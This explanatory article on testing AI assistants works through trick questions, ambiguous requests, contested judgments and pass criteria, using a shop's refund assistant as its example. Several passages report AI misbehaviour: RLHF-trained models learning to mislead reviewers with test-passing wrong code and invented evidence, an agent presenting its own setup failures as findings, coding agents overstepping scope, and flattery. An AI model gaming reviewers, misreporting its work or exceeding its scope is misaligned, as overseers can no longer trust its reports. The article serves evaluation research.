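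The models' mistakes can also be read charitably. Someone who types a famous riddle with one word wrong may have misremembered it, in which case the famous answer is the helpful one. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is rational because nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this particular question has one. Their reply seems right for testing, since the shop loses six dollars whether or not the assistant's guess was reasonable.

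### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away and I want to wash my car, should I walk or drive? Most chat assistants recommended walking, which is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that only five of the models answered correctly on repeated trials.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct answer proves little. A model may recommend driving because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card can show which. A model that took the car into account will now recommend walking, while one that tends to recommend driving will still recommend it.

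Their first experiment used seven open-weight models, whose internals can be inspected, so the researchers could measure how strongly each one leaned towards "walk" or "drive". They placed the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same with a coffee shop. Distance should decide the answer for the coffee shop but make no difference for the car wash. Yet in every model, the preference changed with distance in much the same way for both. Wanting to wash the car shifted the answer some way towards driving, but distance still had a large effect. Six of the seven models recommended walking to the car wash at short range and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer at every distance, but mainly because it had hardly any preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

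A broader test of 14 models covered other hidden conditions, such as a pharmacy that can't fill a particular prescription. The models averaged 61.5% on questions where an object has to be at the destination, as the car does, and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds of question.

For the most careful test, Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate matched pairs and kept 100. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the sensible choice, because a person can carry a lamp. Five people rated every version, and at least four had to agree on the right action. Two auditors then checked that only the intended fact had changed. Good pairs are hard to write. When the researchers audited 100 pairs from their own broader test, only four met their standard for a small edit.

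Ten models then answered each version seven times. The table shows how often some of them chose the more demanding option, such as driving, when the hidden condition applied and when it didn't:

| | Condition applies | Condition removed | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
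| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures. The human row is somewhat flattering, because the same ratings decided which pairs to keep.)

If *a* is the percentage in the first column and *b* the percentage in the second, accuracy over both halves is (*a* + 100 − *b*)/2. For Claude Opus 4.6 that gives (100 + 82)/2 = 91%. It came fourth on the pairs, but a test of only questions like the original car-wash one would have given it a perfect score and first place. All ten models applied a condition that was absent more often than they overlooked one that was present, so the one-sided score overstated the accuracy of every model. The models also still made the original mistake. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

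Fixes need to be tested with the same care. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 85% on the car-wash question with a prompt that made it spell out the task before answering. But Jo scored only the version where driving is right. Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models and scored both halves of each pair. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically clear improvement, of about 4 points.

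Each version in a pair also needs its own rule for passing. When Li and colleagues gave a model judge the same notes for both versions, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions where the condition no longer applied.

### Easier puzzles, worse answers

Reasoning mode helps with altered puzzles, but it didn't eliminate failures on them in 2025. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents 97 well-known puzzles, each made trivial by a small edit. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether all the chameleons can become the same colour. They can't, because that would require two of the starting numbers to be equal or to differ by a multiple of three. The edited version changes the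 13 to 15, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the trivial versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, fell from 75.3% to 19.6%.

The researchers then rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting with the same logic, for instance using football fans who change teams instead of chameleons that change colour. All nine models they tested did better on these. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The reasoning was just as easy in both settings, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle must have lowered their scores. The effect also appears in probability puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a version of the Monty Hall game-show puzzle where the contestant should keep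 the first door, and several models still recommended switching.

### Exam questions and engineering problems

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. Llama 3.3's accuracy on these questions fell from 81% to 43%. Two reasoning models had smaller drops, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini and from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1.

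Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. To choose "none", a model has to rule out every other option, which can be harder than recognising the right one. The models also date from early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

In October 2026, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, a more recent study that comes closer to everyday professional work. Each pair had a solvable version and a version made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down, and the loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm. The flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts the same end 2.84 mm lower than before. The models were not warned that a problem might be flawed, and had to finish with the status "solved"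 or "cannot solve".

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7. Models that solved more ordinary problems did not reliably reject more flawed ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems and GPT-5.5 only 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed ones. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems, but that number overstates its success because it also rejected 14 sound ones. Each time, the only reason it gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

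Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 flawed problems between them. In 11 of those cases, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a repaired version, but still gave the status "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would probably notice this, but software that reads only the status would treat the original problem as solved.

### Where the newest models stand

Models have improved quickly on trick questions, and the claim that they can't cope with them is out of date. On SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test made up largely of such questions, OpenAI's o1-preview once scored 41.7%, and the best score in late 2025 was 76.4%. Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9% by June 2026, according to Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results. By September, Tabbit listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human baseline of 83.7%, which comes from only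 nine people.

The mistakes AI models still make on simple tasks mostly involve images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models in November on elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer four similar versions of a task correctly, four times each. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers. The four versions of a task share the same logic, so they test consistency more than resistance to shortcuts.

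The newest models can still fail on unfamiliar objects. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 mazes. Astra solved 11 of the 15 ordinary mazes and Opus 5.5 solved 7. Neither solved any of the 35 that contained a switch and a gate, reportedly because both models applied "a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object." The same two models caught every flawed engineering problem, so a good result on one kind of pattern-breaking case is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

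*The Riddle Riddle* and the walk-or-drive pairs used older models than these, so their scores shouldn't be read as current. Their methods still apply.

### Does anybody ask questions like these?

Scores on these tests don't predict how often models will fail in practice. No customer will ask a refund assistant about a cowboy, and researchers tend to pick questions that models get wrong. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 requests that hide an impossibility, such as a plan to fill up an electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. But the researchers kept requests that a strong model had already failed, and they say they wanted to expose weaknesses rather than estimate how common these failures are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues likewise kept only tasks that at least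 one earlier model had failed.

These failures can still cause harm, because cases that break a familiar pattern come up in ordinary work as well as in tests designed to trick the system. For example, a supplier might send the same invoice twice, a patient might ask for a repeat prescription after becoming pregnant, or an engineer might get a reading from a faulty gauge.

Wu and colleagues also found that models often failed to use knowledge they had. When the researchers took some of the failed requests and asked about the obstacle without the rest of the task, the models could often supply the missing fact. A shop therefore can't test its assistant by asking whether it should refund a delivery fee that nobody paid. The assistant will probably answer correctly but may still refund such a fee when a customer complains.

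There is little evidence from real deployments. All these studies used test cases that researchers wrote, generated or adapted from puzzles and exams, rather than a random sample of requests from a working product, so they can't show how many customers run into such a failure. The shop can estimate this by labeling a random sample of its own requests, but whoever labels them needs to see the order records. A customer who asks for the fee back a second time may write exactly what an honest first-time complainant would, so anyone who reads only the message will label it as typical.

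### Pairs for the refund assistant

The shop could start with one typical case. A customer writes that a parcel came a week late and asks for the delivery fee back. The record shows a $6 fee, a delay of seven days and no earlier refund, so the assistant should pay $6. Each row below changes one thing:

| Change | Right response |
|---|---|
| The record shows free delivery | Pay nothing and explain that there was no fee |
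| The record shows that a colleague refunded the fee yesterday | Pay nothing and mention the earlier refund |
| The record shows that the customer chose the later date | Pay nothing and explain that the parcel came on the chosen day |
| The customer wants an explanation for the delay instead of money | Explain the delay and pay nothing |
| The record shows a blue parcel instead of a red one | Pay $6, as before |

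The blue parcel is a control, similar to the irrelevant remark about the couch's fabric cover that Li and colleagues added. If the assistant stops paying because the parcel is blue, it is reacting to the edit itself, and its success on the other rows is weaker evidence.

Some pairs should work in the opposite direction. For example, a message might look like fraud because it comes from a new account and demands a large refund immediately, but the record shows the courier has admitted losing the parcel. Without cases like this, a team could fix the wrongful refunds and end up with an assistant that refuses refunds to honest customers.

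The grader should check the payment as well as the reply, because Yang and Wang's results suggest that an assistant could correctly tell the customer that delivery was free and then refund $6 anyway.

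## How can a system be tested on requests that have no single right answer?

In the late-parcel pairs, the order record always determined what the refund assistant should do. Ambiguous cases still have no single right answer after the assistant has read the record.

### Missing facts, conflicting rules and contested judgments

Sometimes a request is missing a fact. Suppose a customer writes, "The shoes arrived with a torn sole, please refund them," but the order contains two pairs, one for $60 and one for $90. The order record can't show which pair is torn, but the customer knows.

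Sometimes the shop's rules conflict. Its help page gives customers 30 days to report damage, the policy in the system prompt gives them 14, and a customer writes on day 20. Only the shop can decide which rule applies, so asking the customer won't help. Recent tests include such conflicts on purpose. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a developer has to work out an online retailer's support policy from company records that sometimes conflict, and only the simulated client knows which version is current. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the instructions tell a support agent never to say that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with Finance. Nobody has sent it to Finance, so the benchmark counts a reply that follows the instruction as wrong.

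Competent experts sometimes disagree even when they know all the facts and only one rule applies. For example, a customer wears a pair of boots around the house for an evening and returns them with faint creases, but the store's policy accepts only "unused" goods. One experienced manager might refund the full price, another might hold back part of it, and a third might refuse.

### How an unclear request can have a clear pass rule

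Anthropic recommends test cases on which "two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict." Ambiguous requests can meet this standard because the experts judge the assistant's response, and they can agree on that without knowing what the customer meant. For example, two support managers who can't tell which pair of shoes is torn would both pass an assistant that asks and fail one that immediately refunds the $90 pair.

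The advice does rule out cases that are ambiguous by accident. Anthropic describes a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checks only one location, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. In a proper ambiguous case, the test writer leaves out a detail deliberately and writes the pass rule to allow for it.

Several kinds of response can pass, depending on who has the answer and how much harm a wrong guess would do:

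| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The customer knows and the record doesn't show it | Which pair has the torn sole? |
| State an assumption | A wrong guess is easy to correct | A delivery estimate "for the address on your account" |
| Offer both readings | Covering them takes a sentence or two | A customer types only "returns" |
| Decline to answer | Nobody at the shop can know | Will the customer's bank charge a fee? |
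| Pass to a person | The decision belongs to the shop | The 14-day and 30-day rules |

The assistant should look things up before it asks. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, penalizes an agent that silently chooses between "after noon" and "afternoon", but under its grading instructions agents should also use look-ups, which take little effort, to resolve ambiguity. An assistant that asks for an order number it could have found should therefore fail. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) makes a similar point by separating unclear questions from missing documents and from a model's lack of ability. Asking the user helps with the first, but probably not with the other two.

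### Testing for needless questions

As with refunds and refusals, the test set needs both cases where the assistant should ask and cases where asking is a mistake. One control for the torn-sole message is an order with a single pair of shoes. A subtler one is an order with two identical pairs at $60 each. The assistant still can't tell from the order which pair is torn, but it should refund $60 either way.

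Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, turn this idea into a measurement. For each missing fact, they consider every plan the agent could commit to without asking, and work out how badly each could turn out:

value of the fact = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is true, loss if it is false)

If one plan is best either way, as with the identical pairs, the value of asking is zero. With the $60 and $90 pairs, any immediate refund is wrong under one of the two possibilities, so asking has value.

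### Putting a price on questions and mistakes

Suppose 100 customers report a torn sole. In 80 cases the order contains one pair of shoes, and in 20 it contains two different pairs. The shop estimates that a wrong refund costs it $25 in corrections and goodwill and that a question costs $2 in delay and annoyance. It compares three assistants, one of which guesses whenever it doesn't know and is right half the time. (All the figures are invented, and they assume that customers answer and the assistant then pays correctly.)

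| Assistant | Right refund in first reply | Wrong refunds | Questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 90 | 10 | 0 | $250 |
| Asks when the pairs differ | 80 | 0 | 20 | $40 |
| Asks every customer | 0 | 0 | 100 | $200 |

On plain accuracy, the guesser wins by 90% to 80%. Once errors have a price, it is the most expensive of the three, and even the assistant that pesters everybody costs less. If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile when

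(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

At these prices, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 8%. The guesser would beat the selective assistant only if each question cost more than $12.50.

The problem is partly that the accuracy score counts only the first reply. If the test lets the customer answer, the selective assistant gets all 100 refunds right. Many tests don't allow this, or give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing and so helps to explain why models state falsehoods confidently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, proposes that a test's instructions should state how confident a model must be before it answers. A penalty for wrong answers also sets a confidence threshold.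 If a right answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero and a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

Some harms should not be weighed against benefits at all. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) treats a refund issued in error as a cost to weigh against benefits, but puts a fixed limit on the probability of severe failures such as disclosing sensitive personal data. If two customers have similar names and the assistant guesses which one is writing, it might reveal one customer's address to the other. The score should not let the assistant make up for that disclosure by asking fewer clarifying questions.

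### Agents that had to ask for missing facts

Research on ambiguity began with short questions. AmbigQA and ClariQ, both from 2020, tested ambiguous questions where asking for clarification takes almost no effort, and *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) compared people with models on instructions that could mean either of two tasks. Recent experiments test agents on long tasks, where a wrong assumption at the start can ruin all the work that follows.

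Tang and colleagues tested four models in November 2026 on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent received a request and incomplete records, and a simulated staff member had the missing facts. Some of those facts changed the best plan, while others looked just as important but didn't change it. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the route, and vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't.

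When the models received every fact at the start, between 5% and 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask, the figures were much worse:

| Model | Questions per task | Impossible first plans | Impossible final plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

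The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate ones. On a group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average and still learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

The last column shows why the first plan needs its own score. The staff member could reject a plan, and the agent could then revise it up to twice. Three models whose first plans scored very differently had nearly equal scores after revision, because even a model that asks poor questions can learn from a rejection that something is wrong. A shop that grades only the end of a conversation would miss the same kind of difference, although its customers would notice an initial wrong refund.

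The test was harder than many real conversations because the staff member answered only questions about specific objects. Asking "Any other constraints?" got no information, whereas a helpful colleague would probably have mentioned the 10:00 deadline. But real people can also be less helpful than simulated ones. After a wrong plan, human participants left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user, so Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated user to behave more like the participants.

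### Agents that guessed

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vague instructions in software maintenance, where a wrong guess can delete something. They worded 69 kinds of job, such as removing an old branch from a code repository, in 32 ways each, keeping the files and tools the same. The agents could act without anyone's approval. Five combinations of model and harness went beyond the intended target or scope in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. When an agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs if the instruction named a unique target, but in 8.6% if it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Agents acted almost as often on shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%).

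These results can be priced in the same way as the refunds:

| | Right action only | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |

DeepSeek-v4 took the right action more often. But if a right action earns one point and a question earns zero, Haiku scores higher once the penalty for an overstep exceeds about 0.8 points. At that penalty both agents' totals are roughly zero, and at any higher penalty it would be better to use neither without supervision. The comparison puts Haiku at a disadvantage, though, because a run ended when the agent asked a question. If every question had received an answer and led to the right action, Haiku's success rate would have been 65.9%.

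In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask a user about missing details. They deleted details from well-specified tasks and ran agents on each version several times to find out whether the deletion mattered. They counted a detail as critical if every run failed without it. When every run succeeded, the agent could infer the detail, so the case is good for checking whether agents ask needless questions. On 100 altered software-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 69% at least once in three trials without a user to consult and 91% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% either way, since it asked questions in only 11% of trials.

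Pu and colleagues also report the improvement per question, which discourages excessive questions but can mislead. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio, at 0.24 points per question against 0.04 for GPT-5.2, but it gained only 4.8 points in total, while GPT-5.2 gained 6.5. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system can score well on a ratio by doing very little using very few resources. Subtracting a penalty for the questions from the value of the improvement avoids this problem.

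How often an agent asks the user questions also depends on its setup. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 trials when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help, but it asked only 124, and gained less from the answers, when they told it that the user was very busy. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. These are older models, but this is another reason to test the assistant in the setup that customers will use.

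A test can also leave out too much information. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 20 combinations of model and harness on 48 tasks. When they removed the restrictions from the instructions, agents completed 77.5% of the runs but succeeded in none, because every completed run broke a restriction that was no longer in the instructions. This is a good reason for users to state their restrictions, but it is weaker evidence about the agents' judgment, since an agent can't be expected to ask about a rule unless something hints that it exists. A fairer test case would include a clue, such as a file marked "confidential".

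### Scoring a judgment that experts contest

Asking doesn't help with the worn boots, because no further fact would settle the matter. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 such cases around vague passages in Amazon's return policy and combined each with 10 simulated customers. Four models then handled all 400 scenarios, and the outcomes included full refunds, partial refunds, replacements and refusals.

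All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios. Agreement among four is a demanding standard, but pairs of models also agreed rarely. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matched in 21.1% of a smaller sample. Outcomes also varied when the same model was run repeatedly. GPT-4.1's outcomes matched 69.5% of the time and gpt-oss-120b's 28.6%, although some of this variation came from the simulated customers, whose messages also changed between runs. A test can fail an assistant for inconsistency even if each outcome is defensible, since two customers with the same boots shouldn't get different refunds.

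The shop can judge the outcomes themselves by asking several experts and keeping all their answers. Suppose that of ten managers, six would refund the boots in full, three would refund part and one would refuse. A majority label makes "full refund" the only right answer, so a partial refund, which three managers favour, is marked just as wrong as a refusal. It also sets a standard that the managers can't meet, since two of them picked at random would agree only 40% of the time (18 of the 45 possible pairs). An assistant that gives a full refund agrees with a random manager 60% of the time, and one that refuses agrees 10% of the time.

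For a single case, the shop might accept any outcome that at least two managers chose. Over many contested cases, it can check whether the assistant agrees with individual managers about as often as the managers agree with each other.

The shop can choose one outcome for returns like the boots and write it into the policy, which makes them an ordinary case, or it can have the assistant pass them to staff. The assistant shouldn't copy the spread of managers' answers by paying in full six times out of ten, because customers with the same claim would then get different refunds by chance. Copying the spread would be right if the assistant's job were to predict what managers think.

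### Is the disagreement real?

A sceptic would say that most disagreement comes from poor instructions or careless labelling, and that keeping every answer preserves the mistakes. This objection is partly right. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed grading errors and ambiguous task descriptions and gave it a less restrictive harness. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed, but the low score was not mostly due to the difficulty of the subject.

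The evidence that the tasks in *DRIP-R* are truly ambiguous is mixed. For ten of the tasks, two people marked which outcomes were plausible without seeing any model's answer, and they disagreed substantially. This supports the claim, but the sample is very small. In a separate exercise, experts rated conversations on five-point scales. They gave exactly the same score 23% of the time, and on most measures they agreed no more than chance would predict. Borkakoty and colleagues take this as another sign of ambiguity, but unclear definitions of the scale points would produce the same result.

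To find out whether experts really disagree, a team can give each of them some of the same cases again a few weeks later. Experts who contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict their colleagues are either careless or choosing almost at random, while stable differences between people suggest real disagreement. The team can also mix in a few cases with obvious answers to catch anyone who is rushing.

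The experts should also give a reason for each answer. If one manager refused the boots because she missed a note in the record, the case needs a clearer layout. If two managers understood "unused" differently, the instructions need to define the word more clearly. If they understood the facts and the rule the same way but weighed them differently, the disagreement is probably a real difference in judgment.

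Finally, the team can rewrite the instructions and have a new group label the same cases. If agreement rises, the old wording probably caused some of the disagreement. But an instruction such as "refuse all worn footwear" will also raise agreement, because the experts no longer have to use their own judgment. That is fine if the shop's management chose the rule, but not if whoever wrote the labelling guide added it just to make the labels more consistent.

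## What should count as a pass?

A reviewer who reads the refund assistant's replies and marks the ones that look right will mostly measure how well the assistant writes. Language models write politely and confidently even when they are wrong, and the mistakes that cost the shop money, such as refunding the wrong amount, often don't show in the reply. The shop therefore has to define a correct response in writing before anyone sees the responses to be graded.

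### When people approve wrong answers

Training can widen the gap between how convincing a response is and how correct it is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the model until it scores well with that program. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes. One small model answered questions about long passages and another wrote programs. For each task, people judged responses to 250 questions, produced before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Readers saw the model's argument for one of two answers and had three minutes to choose between them. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

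| | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Rise in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Reading, trained on ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. A coin flip between two answers is wrong half the time, so the readers in the second row did worse than chance.

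The programming half of the experiment shows how a weak pass rule produces this result. In a pilot study, reviewers had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. A program was correct only if it passed every test, an average of 34 per problem. After training, the model wrote partly wrong programs that still passed all the tests reviewers came up with, and its code was harder to read. The model trained on the reading task learned to invent evidence or quote selectively from the passage.

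Those models are long obsolete, and reviewers with more time would probably have caught more. But a manager who skims a hundred refund conversations before a launch doesn't have much time either. Even OpenAI relied on users' approval in 2025 when it released a ChatGPT update that turned out to flatter people.

Newer models still make plausible mistakes, though more sophisticated ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who read only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt the finding.

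### From a business need to criteria

The shop wants to pay the right amount, once, to customers who are owed money, and nothing to anyone else, so the first thing to check is the payment record. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked", but what matters is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals*, would test whether an order-cancellation agent picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer.

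Other requirements are easier to find with a checklist. According to Anthropic, the video-editing company Descript tests whether its agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. For a refund assistant, avoiding breakage means never violating a list of conditions, however good the rest of its work is. Whether it did what the user asked depends on the outcome in the records. Doing it well covers matters of degree, such as how clearly the assistant explains a decision. The shop should also limit cost and time, since a correct refund that takes 40 messages is too slow and expensive.

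Anthropic's guide gives an example refund case with most of these parts. The records must show a processed refund and a resolved ticket. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. A model judge checks whether the agent shows empathy, explains itself clearly and bases its replies on the shop's policy. The test also records response times and the amount of text processed, but sets no limit on them.

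The $100 ceiling is a sensible safety condition, but it doesn't check that the refund amount is right. If the pair with the torn sole cost $60 and the assistant refunded $90 for the other pair, the case would pass. Anthropic meant the case only as an example of the format, but the same mistake is easy to make in a real test, because copying a ceiling from case to case is easier than working out the right amount for each one.

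### One refund case in full

Suppose a customer buys two lamps at $48 each with a 25%-off code. Four days after delivery, the customer writes that one lamp arrived cracked, attaches a clear photo, and asks for the money back. The shop's policy is to refund the price paid for any item reported as damaged within 14 days, so the right refund is 0.75 × $48 = $36.

| Part | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The payment system shows exactly one refund on this order, for $36.00, to the card that paid for it |
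| Outcome | The order record shows one lamp as damaged and refunded, and the other lamp unchanged |
| Never | Telling the customer that a refund has gone through when the payment system hasn't confirmed it |
| Never | Disclosing another customer's data, or changing another order |
| Quality | At least 4 points out of 6: up to 2 each for explaining the amount, acknowledging the damage, and saying what happens next |
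| Limits | No questions to the customer, no more than two minutes, and no more than 20 cents in computing costs |

A response passes only if it meets both outcome criteria, violates neither "never" condition, earns 4 points for quality and stays within the limits. The limit on questions is zero because the photo and the order already contain everything the assistant needs. The points need definitions too. For explaining the amount, a response might get 0 points if it gives no reason, 1 if it mentions a discount, and 2 if it shows how the discount leads to $36.

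Now suppose the assistant replies: "I'm so sorry about your lamp, that must have been really disappointing! I've refunded the full $48 to your card, and you'll see it in three to five days. Thank you for letting us know, and I hope you enjoy the other one."

The assistant did request a $48 refund, but the payment system rejected it because the customer had paid only $36. The assistant didn't try again, so the customer will get nothing. The response fails both outcome criteria and violates the first "never" condition. A grader who saw only the text would give it no points for explaining the amount but full marks for sympathy and for saying what happens next. The total would be 4 points, which is enough to pass on quality.

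Conversely, a reply that says only "Refunded $36" after a correct payment meets the outcome criteria but earns too few points for quality. Both responses fail under the rule, but the shop should record why each one failed, because the fixes are different. It would fix the first by changing how the assistant handles payment errors, and the second by changing a line in the system prompt.

Before using a case, it helps to write a response that should pass, which Anthropic calls a reference solution, and run it through the graders. A pass shows that the task is possible and that the graders work. Anthropic also warns that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Here, for instance, the system prompt might not mention that refunds follow the discounted price.

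### How high to set the bar

The criteria determine whether a single response passes. The shop also has to decide what share of responses must pass before it lets the assistant deal with customers. A round number such as 90% has no particular justification, and the shop can use the costs to choose a better threshold.

Say that a member of staff handles a request for $1.20 and the assistant does it for 20 cents, which saves $1. If *s* is the saving per request and *L* is the cost of a failure, the assistant breaks even when its pass rate is

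1 − *s*/*L*

With the invented failure costs and pass rates from the shop's 200-case test set, and assuming for now that staff make no mistakes, this gives:

| Slice | Cost of a failure | Pass rate needed to break even | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | $4 | 75% | 95% |
| Ambiguous | $10 | 90% | 60% |
| Pattern-breaking | $150 | 99.3% | 40% |

The assistant is good enough for typical requests but falls far short on the others. The shop probably can't sort requests reliably enough to give it only the typical ones, because requests that break the pattern look typical until somebody checks the record.

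In that case, the shop needs to look at the total. Over 10,000 requests, the assistant saves $10,000 and its failures cost $23,000. Failures on typical and ambiguous requests cost $5,000, which leaves $5,000 of the savings to cover failures on the 200 pattern-breaking requests. Each of those failures costs $150, so the shop can afford 33 of them, and the assistant has to pass about 83% of the 200 requests for the shop to break even. This is lower than 99.3% because the profit on typical requests pays for some of the losses elsewhere.

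Staff make mistakes too. If they get 5% of the pattern-breaking requests wrong, their errors cost $1,500, and the assistant would need to pass only 78% to match them. A shop that demands perfection from the assistant may therefore keep a more expensive process that also makes errors. But the break-even pass rate is a minimum, and the estimate of $150 may be wrong, so a cautious manager would require a higher one.

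The "never" conditions stay outside this calculation, as severe failures do in *RADE*. One disclosed address in testing should stop a release. Because even 300 clean trials can't rule out a 1% failure rate, the shop's other software should also enforce these conditions where it can. The payment system in the lamp example did this when it blocked a refund larger than the customer's payment.

### Would a client or employer accept the work?

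Automatic tests are cheap, so developers tend to build pass rules out of whatever software can check. METR (2025), a group that measures what AI agents can do, compared such tests with human judgment on programming tasks. METR picked one of the agent's runs at random for each task. Its staff then judged whether the resulting pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, was good enough to merge without substantial extra work, and compared their verdicts with the automatic scores. They looked for five kinds of problem:

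- core functions that are missing or wrong
- too few tests for the new code
- missing or incorrect documentation
- faulty formatting or type declarations
- other weaknesses in the quality of the code

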